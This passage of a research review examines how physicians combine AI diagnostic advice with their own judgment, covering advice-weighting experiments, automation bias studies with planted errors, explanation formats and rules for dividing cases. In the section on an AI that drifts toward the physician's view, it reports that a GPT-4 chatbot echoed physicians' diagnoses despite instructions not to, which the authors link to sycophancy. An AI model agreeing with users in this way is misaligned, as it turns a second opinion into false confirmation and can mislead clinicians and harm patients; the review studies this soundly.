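Participants without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. In the physician trials, language model assistance either helped or made no clear difference. Physicians know which symptoms to report and can recognize an implausible diagnosis, so they probably lose less at both stages. The models in the British study also date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions for users.

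### Why people discount advice

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before chatbots existed, mostly with human advisers. In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the person moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

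For example, a physician who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 45%. The physician has moved 15 points out of a possible 50, so the weight of advice is 0.3. Ignoring the AI would give a weight of 0, and adopting its estimate would give 1. (The weight of 0.26 estimated for the radiologists applies to log-odds, so it is not directly comparable.)

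A weight of 0.3 on advice is too low only if a higher weight would make the final estimate more accurate. When two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, a simple average. *Seeking advice* describes averaging as usually the most successful strategy, but people only sometimes combine their own estimate with the advice.

A more accurate adviser should get more weight. If neither the person nor the adviser tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the adviser is the square of the person's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. If a physician is typically off by 20 points and an AI by 10, the AI's weight should be 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8.

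In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which the paper calls egocentric discounting. They also formed views of advisers quickly, and advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for somebody else's. Yaniv (2012) describes this explanation and reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

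A lack of reasons doesn't seem to fully explain why physicians discount AI suggestions. Language models, unlike image classifiers, can give reasons for their suggestions. The physicians in the study by McDuff and colleagues could read the model's reasons for each diagnosis, but they still kept little of its advantage in choosing the leading one. The study can't rule out that the reasons helped somewhat, because no group saw the diagnoses without them.

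Discounting advice may also be more sensible than it looks in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that people bring habits from a world where trusting the wrong adviser can do serious harm. Physicians have an obvious reason for such a habit, because they are responsible for the patient whatever the AI recommends.

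These findings concern advice in general. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a formula or program even when it is more accurate than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated one cause in five studies. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory predicted how well business students had done in their degree. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and learned how each had turned out. Participants then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

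The model's predictions were more accurate and would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet participants who had watched the model make predictions were less confident in it and chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not put participants off their own predictions in the same way.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's, and for 83% of them the model had done better. Even those who saw the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results. That difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

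Aversion of this kind depends on seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In a vignette trial, physicians who aren't told the right answers can lose confidence in the AI only through errors they notice themselves or through earlier experience. Participants in the original study also had a stricter choice than physicians do, because they had to use either the model's predictions or their own for every case. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, which physicians in the trials could always do.

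By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that laypeople followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker among professional forecasters and when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper on algorithm aversion concerns how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, although others cite it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general.

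The two results are therefore compatible. People may trust an algorithm more than a stranger, trust themselves more than either, and lose faith in the algorithm once they see it fail.

None of these psychological experiments tested physicians making medical decisions. Expertise may increase the resistance. Besides the result for professional forecasters, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

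The chest X-ray experiment comes closest to a direct test on physicians, because it measured how far radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction. But all of the advice came from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the radiologists resisted it because it came from a machine or would have given a colleague's opinion just as little weight. Researchers could test this by showing a group of radiologists identical predictions and telling half the group that the source was another radiologist.

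## When overriding the AI helps and when following it harms

A physician who discounts an AI's suggestions misses some correct answers but avoids some of the AI's errors. Whether the team outperforms the AI depends on which happens more often.

### The condition for beating the AI

When every answer is either right or wrong, three numbers determine the team's accuracy:

- a is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right.
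- r is the share of those cases in which the physician's final answer is also right.
- w is the share of the AI's errors that the physician corrects.

The team gets credit for the correct AI answers that survive and for the errors that the physician corrects:

team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

To beat the AI, the team's accuracy has to exceed a, which simplifies to

(1 − a) × w > a × (1 − r)

A physician-AI team is more accurate than the AI alone only if the physician corrects the AI's wrong answers in more cases than they change its correct answers to wrong ones.

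Suppose a physician corrects half of the AI's errors (w = 0.5). If the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, the physician corrects 15 of its 30 errors, so the team does worse than the AI alone only if the physician also changes more than 15 of the 70 correct answers (21%) to wrong ones. If the AI is right in 90 cases, the physician corrects only 5 errors, and the limit drops to 5 of the 90 correct answers (5.6%).

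| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases (w = 0.5) | Share of correct answers the physician can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 21% |
| 80% | 10 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if w ÷ (1 − r), the physician's rate of correcting wrong answers divided by their rate of changing right answers to wrong ones, exceeds a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. This ratio must exceed about 2.3 if the AI is 70% accurate, 9 if it is 90% accurate, and 99 if it is 99% accurate. A physician whose overrides improve on today's AI could therefore worsen the results of a more accurate one, even with the same skill.

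A physician who always accepts the AI's answer has an r of 1 and a w of 0, and matches the AI exactly. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that a person who follows this rule will do better than one working unaided whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. That raises the question of why a person should take part at all, legal and ethical reasons aside.

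The junior specialists who reviewed the PULSE system's diagnoses would have done better if they had followed that rule. Each ended up wrong in 4 to 10 of the cases that PULSE got right, but right in at most 3 of the cases that it got wrong.

The condition gives every case equal weight, but cases are seldom equally important. Suppose correcting an AI error prevents three times as much harm as replacing a correct answer with a wrong one causes. A physician who corrects half the errors of a 90% accurate AI then does more good than harm as long as they replace fewer than about 17% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

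### Physicians who receive wrong answers

Researchers plant errors in an AI's advice to measure how often physicians resist them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

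Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no clear difference to anyone's accuracy. This is some evidence that radiologists who discount an AI's predictions would treat a colleague's opinion much the same way.

Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy far more than labeling the advice as AI did. Among radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was inaccurate, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Gaube and colleagues call those who were always wrong "susceptible," but two cases are too few to tell whether a particular physician is. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, about 25% would fail both times and 25% would succeed both times, close to the observed results. Everyone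 received advice on every case, so some of the wrong diagnoses might have occurred without it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

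The suggestions were therefore 70% accurate. The middle columns of the table give r and w for each group, and the last column gives team accuracy, calculated with the formula.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

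Even the very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They still corrected enough errors to score slightly higher than the suggestions alone, 71% to 70%. They rejected 17.7% of the correct suggestions, just under the 19.5% at which they would have only matched the AI. If the suggestions had been right 90% of the time and the radiologists had corrected wrong ones and rejected right ones at the same rates, they would have scored 79%, about 11 points below the AI.

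These numbers are weak evidence about any real product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. The researchers also chose how often that advice would be wrong.

Two studies of real AI systems included readings without the AI, which makes it easier to tell how much harm the AI's wrong output did. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks possible aneurysms. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without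 the AI.

The other study, by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze settled on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time than when they read alone.

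The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The AI displayed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already worried. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on their own, but only two did so after seeing the AI's marks, which had scores of 10% and 35%. However, the readings with AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the change.

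In a much larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) compared AI's benefits with its harms. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model.

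The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). If these effects held in practice, an AI that gave biased predictions in more than about one case in five would lower accuracy overall.

Language models can also mislead physicians, even those who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered writing prompts and evaluating AI output critically. Each physician received six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

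Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Half of the flawed set was accurate, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that using the recommendations was optional and that only about 70% of the physicians in each group did so. All participants had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

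In the experiments with planted errors, between a quarter and half of the advice was wrong or came from a biased model. These experiments show how wrong advice affects physicians, but estimating the harm in a hospital would also require knowing how often its AI is wrong and for which patients.

### Why the same physicians make both errors

Physicians in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial gained little from a model that far outperformed them, while physicians in Pakistan made errors by following a model's wrong suggestions. Both can happen because physicians can't see whether a suggestion is right and must judge it by how plausible it looks. They may therefore reject a correct answer that looks odd or accept a wrong one that looks convincing.

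In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its answers look to a physician as follows.

| How the AI's answer looks | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 60 | 8 |
| Doubtful | 15 | 6 |
| Implausible | 5 | 6 |

Assume that an AI answers 80 of 100 cases correctly, that a physician who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one half of the time, and that a physician who rejects a correct answer always ends up wrong. A trusting physician, who rejects only implausible answers, accepts 14 of the AI's 20 errors, corrects 3, and loses 5 correct answers, for a score of 78. A skeptical physician, who also rejects doubtful answers, accepts only 8 errors and corrects 6, but loses 20 correct answers, for a score of 66.

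Both physicians reject some of the AI's correct answers and accept some of its wrong ones. Telling the skeptic to trust the AI more would lead them to keep 15 more correct answers but also accept 6 more wrong ones. Telling the trusting physician to be more careful would do the reverse. Neither instruction makes either physician better at recognizing which answers are wrong.

The trade can be uneven. In this example, more trust raises the score because the AI is usually right, and complete trust would raise it to 80, the AI's own score. Trust alone can't raise it further, and it puts patients at risk if the AI is worse than expected. To do better than 80, the physician needs to be able to spot wrong answers more easily. If only 1 correct answer and 10 wrong ones looked implausible, rejecting those 11 would give a score of 84.

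The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also made both errors. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight, yet its uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

### Whether explanations expose errors

An explanation could help physicians tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones if the wrong answers came with visibly worse reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning about half of their clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 without, a difference of 2.3 points that could easily be due to chance (−2.7 to 7.2). The standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 without.

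The confidence interval is consistent with explanations preventing a good part of the harm, but not all of it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. An image that shows where a model found its evidence may not reveal that the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

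Language models can give their reasons in words, which are easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of GPT-4 output on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases that combined a short description with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

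Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists decide when to follow GPT-4 and when to override it.

The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and the second for cases in which it was not.

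| Format | GPT-4 alone, first choice right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning accepted GPT-4's errors much less often than those who saw the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes physicians less likely to think of a sixth possibility. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis accepted errors no more often than those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped them accept correct answers more than it helped them catch mistakes.

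Part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. However, on the cases where GPT-4 was either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. GPT-4 made only four errors when it reasoned step by step, so the evidence about how radiologists handle such errors comes from four cases.

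GPT-4 alone still outscored every group of radiologists. Based on the adherence rates, the 23 radiologists who saw its reasoning together rejected about 64 of its 92 wrong diagnoses and at most 34 of its 368 correct ones. Because this group scored lower than GPT-4, it must have corrected fewer diagnoses than it made wrong, which means it corrected fewer than 34. At least 30 of the 64 rejections therefore replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. On a hard case, a physician who recognizes that an AI is wrong may not know the right diagnosis either.

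Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations of diagnoses made physicians agree with those diagnoses more often, although many of the explanations contained errors.

### Whether stated confidence helps

An AI can also report its confidence, which in principle helps by dividing the cases into groups with different break-even points. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time is 98% accurate on the 60 cases in which it is confident and 78% accurate on the other 40. A physician who corrects half of the AI's errors in each group can wrongly override up to about 14% of its correct answers in the less certain group before doing worse than the AI alone, but only about 1% in the confident group. The physician should therefore accept nearly all the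 confident answers and override mainly in the less certain group.

Physicians may already have some doubt about their wrong diagnoses, which a display of the AI's uncertainty could build on. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, participants were less confident in their wrong diagnoses, even when they had followed the advice. The researchers therefore recommend that AI tools show their uncertainty, though they did not test this.

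In the chest X-ray experiment, showing physicians the AI's probabilities did not improve their performance on average. To use the AI's stated confidence correctly, a physician must know whether it is accurate and how much of it rests on evidence the physician has already considered.

### The record across many fields

The pattern extends beyond physicians. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams scored lower on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When the AI was better, the shortfall was larger than this overall average. When the person was better, teams outscored the person alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.66).

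Whether overriding the AI helps depends on more than the AI's accuracy. In the experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs, the AI was equally accurate on both tasks. People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors on the birds to reach their score. On the hotel reviews, they made the score worse by about four answers per hundred, because they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

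Results also depended on the kind of task. Teams trailed the better solo performer by 0.27 when deciding among a fixed set of options and led by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. That lead is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Writing a treatment plan is more like creating something than naming a diagnosis is, which fits the better results in the GPT-4 management trial.

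These averages are only a rough guide to any one case, because 98% of the variation among the experiments reflected real differences rather than chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it uses the higher of the two solo scores, which tends to include some luck. The search ended in June 2023, before the trials of GPT-4, but the 2026 follow-up by the same researchers found a similar shortfall with generative AI.

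Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the pooled experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both and more to the type of task and how people and AI divide the work.

In a September 2026 reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They found that only ten of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

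The effect of explanations seemed to depend on feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better solo performer by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, teams did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that people can use an explanation to judge an AI's answer only after learning which explanations tend to accompany errors.

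This could plausibly explain why explanations have helped less than expected, but there is little evidence for it. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Learning from feedback is also hard in medicine, because a radiologist may not find out whether a reading was correct until weeks later, if ever.

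Even immediate feedback does not guarantee learning. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the classification was meaningless. After every decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

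In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterward they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

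The physicians' choices helped hide the AI's error. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of every 30 in that group would have recovered, compared with about 14 of 30 in the other group. A physician who counted recoveries without allowing for treatment would have concluded that the AI was right.

That does not explain the results of the second experiment, in which the drug was useless and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, so they saw many untreated patients recover. The correct rating was zero, but they rated the drug 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

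It was not unreasonable for the physicians to trust the label at first, because the disease was invented and they had no other knowledge of it. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensibly deferring to a system that appeared to have been tested, and they warn against applying the result directly to clinical practice. The effect may also have little to do with AI, because members of the public made the same mistake in their earlier experiments, where the instructions did not say that an AI had made the classification.

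## Changing the order of work and dividing cases between physician and AI

Researchers have tried two ways to close the performance gap between assisted physicians and the AI alone. In the first, the physician and the AI both work on every case, but in a fixed order. In the second, called delegation, a fixed rule assigns each case to the physician, the AI or both.

### A chatbot that compares two opinions

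In the 2024 diagnosis trial, physicians who used GPT-4 however they liked scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the same vignettes to 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, but told them when and how to use the AI.

The researchers used a long system prompt, without retraining, to turn GPT-4 into a chatbot for working through a case with a physician. Every physician pasted the whole vignette into it. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could read the chatbot's five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary references such as UpToDate, then pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the vignette. After reading its analysis, they had to revise or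 confirm their answers.

The chatbot could also combine the two analyses in a table. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it, with a short critique. Physicians could then ask the chatbot questions or dispute its reasoning.

| Condition | Mean score | Share of the AI's advantage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 58% |
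| AI first | 85% | 83% |
| AI alone | 87% | |

In the 2024 trial, physicians kept only 11% of the AI's advantage. (The new paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but that is a median. Comparing it with the other groups' means would lower the shares to 47% and 67%.)

The AI-alone score is also easier to interpret than the one from 2024, when GPT-4 scored 92% with answers that physicians may never have seen. Everett and colleagues scored a random sample of the answers that the chatbot had given to the AI-first group. Physicians in that group were therefore shown answers that scored about 87%, and submitted answers that scored 85%.

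### What produced the gain

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to tailoring the chatbot for collaboration, noting that neither the unaided physicians nor the AI alone did better than in the earlier trial. But no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison is between different physicians in different years. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

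Every physician gave the AI the whole case and got a full answer back, and this may be what helped, rather than the comparison table. The table was optional for the AI-first group, which scored at least as well as the group that received it automatically. The explanation without the table is simpler, and it would fit the view that poor prompting held physicians back in 2024.

The trial also had no separate control group. The 75% for conventional resources comes from the AI-second group's answers before they consulted the chatbot. Some of that group's 7-point gain could therefore come from reviewing the case a second time rather than from the chatbot's help. This problem doesn't affect the AI-first group's gain, which is the difference between two randomized groups. Physicians who expect help later might put less work into their first answers, but this probably made little difference, since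 the 75% is close to the 2024 control group's 74%.

The gap between the assisted physicians and the AI alone was not statistically significant, but this does not show they were equally good. The AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers to six cases. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points between the two orders of work, so it could easily miss smaller ones. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6.

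Everett and colleagues also analyzed the final diagnosis and next steps separately, calling them clinically actionable because they determine what happens to the patient. The AI-second group improved by 14.9 points on these parts after consulting the chatbot, about twice its gain on the whole test. Copying the AI's lists of supporting and opposing findings can't explain that improvement, because those findings count in a different part of the score.

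The actionable score rose in 52 of the group's cases and fell in 12, or 8%. In 11 of those 12, it fell by only one point out of four. The trial did not assess whether the lower scores would have harmed a patient. The AI-first group scored even higher on these decisions, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16).

### An AI that drifts toward the physician's view

One reason to ask the physician first is to get two independent opinions. The chatbot's standing prompt instructed it to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but its analysis often followed those answers.

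To measure this, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and checked how often the AI's list included all three diagnoses that a physician in the AI-second group had initially proposed. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had been given the physician's answers and in 3% when it had not. The AI's list included all of the physician's next steps in 52% of cases with those answers and 24% without them.

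The analysis was not planned in advance and covered only two vignettes, but the difference is large. Everett and colleagues connect the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate agreement more highly than correction.

The chatbot listed five diagnoses, so if it repeated three of the physician's, it could add only two new ones. The physician may also take the overlap as confirmation, although the AI would have produced a different list on its own. This is a form of counting the same evidence twice, which the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also seemed to do.

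Telling the model to ignore the physician's answers is unreliable, because the model still generates its reply from text that contains them. Software could instead get the AI's analysis before the physician's answers enter the conversation, and show it only after the physician has answered. Everett and colleagues did not test this.

### Showing AI predictions before or after the first reading

The order of work matters for physicians too, because whichever opinion comes first can act as an anchor. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays of 40 dogs. For each image, the radiologists decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output immediately, while the other eight saw it only after recording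 provisional answers, which they could then revise.

Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which Fogliato and colleagues equate to 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's flags. Their final accuracy of 90% was therefore almost the same as their unaided accuracy, even though the AI was 94% accurate. The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were 91% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

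These percentages overstate how well the AI and the radiologists performed, because only 7% of the findings were present. A reader who marked nothing would have been 93% accurate. The AI did better because it raised fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged 6% of absent findings, compared with 8% and 9% for the two groups of radiologists, but it missed slightly more of the findings that were present.

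Seeing the AI's output first made the radiologists agree with it more, whether or not it was right. The table shows how often each group was correct on the findings that experts seldom dispute.

| Order of work | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output shown immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Provisional answer first | 94% | 66% |

Asking for a provisional answer thus gave some protection against the AI's errors but also lost some of its correct answers. It did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

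The physicians who used the chatbot after answering were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. Even the 14 who never asked the chatbot a question revised their answers. The chatbot gave reasons, while the image AI showed only a score and a flag. Adding a next step to a list is also easier than reversing a yes-or-no decision. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

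In both studies, scores were slightly higher when physicians saw the AI's output first, though neither overall difference was statistically significant. That order should help most when the AI is much more accurate than the physician. With a weaker AI, it could be better for physicians to give a provisional answer first, as protection against the AI's errors.

### Training physicians to use the AI

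Goh and colleagues suggested training as another remedy after the 2024 trial. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. All the physicians first received training in AI, including language models. The trial then compared those who had access to GPT-4o with those who did not.

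The trial later appeared in *Nature Health* with 58 participants. According to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers led it, physicians with GPT-4o had a mean diagnostic reasoning score of 71%, and those with conventional resources scored 43%. The gain was 28 points, compared with 2 points in the 2024 trial.

The trial can't show that the training helped, because all the physicians received it. The physicians without AI also scored much lower than the American physicians in 2024, so they had more room to improve. To test the training, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the physicians and then let all of them use the AI.

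Training also does not make physicians immune to an AI's mistakes, as the later Pakistani trial with planted errors showed.

### A rule for dividing cases

Fixing the order of work and training physicians both keep a physician on every case. Agarwal and colleagues used data from their chest X-ray experiment to calculate what would happen if a hospital instead used the AI's prediction for each patient to assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction.

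Their rule picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = cost of a missed finding × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

The researchers counted a missed finding as one error and a false alarm as half an error, in line with the radiologists' own decisions about follow-up. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, roughly what they had paid, and treated the AI's prediction as free. Since nobody knows what a missed finding costs in dollars, they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

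The table gives an invented example in which a missed finding costs $1,000. The errors are averages per patient.

| AI's prediction | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 errors, $20 | 0.05 errors, $60 | 0.04 errors, $50 |
| 40% | 0.25 errors, $250 | 0.18 errors, $190 | 0.20 errors, $210 |

When the AI's prediction is 5%, seeing it helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better and costs nothing. When the prediction is 40%, the radiologist is better than the AI and does best without seeing the prediction. If a missed finding cost only $100, the AI would handle both kinds of case, because even at a prediction of 40% its errors would cost $25, compared with $28 for the radiologist's errors and time.

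The experiment also found that the AI alone did better than radiologists who saw its predictions in cases where it confidently ruled out a finding, while unaided radiologists did better than the AI in cases where its predictions were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues' main results are for airspace opacity. If a missed opacity costs less than about $100, the best policy is to give almost every case to the AI. As the cost rises, radiologists take more cases, but even when a miss is extremely costly, they take part in only 51%. At that point their $10 fee hardly matters. The AI handles the other 49% alone because it makes better decisions on them than radiologists do, with or without AI help.

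Radiologists work without the AI on most of the cases sent to them. The policy that minimizes errors would also save about $4.90 in radiologists' time per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

The result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the AI's prediction with their own reading. If they combined the two correctly, there would be no reason to withhold the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the share of cases decided by a person and the AI together would then rise steeply once a miss cost more than $100. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision on those.

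Delegation therefore works around radiologists' mistakes in weighing the AI's evidence. If training could correct those mistakes, the best policy would be for radiologists and the AI to work together on most cases.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the policy's results from readings by radiologists who did not know that a rule might take cases away from them. No hospital or laboratory tested the policy itself on radiologists. The calculation also handles one finding at a time, although a single X-ray can show several. If the AI is sure there is no opacity but uncertain about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, so the hospital saves little time.

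The calculation also uses the expert panel as its standard. The AI was no better than a typical radiologist when judged by the other radiologists' readings instead, so the best policy under that standard would probably assign it fewer cases.

### Why confidence alone is a poor guide

A hospital without such data might try a simpler rule and follow whichever is more confident, the physician or the AI. This can go wrong even if both state their uncertainty accurately. For example, the physician and the AI might each give every one of 200 patients a probability of either 90% or 40%.

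| Physician | AI | Patients | With the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

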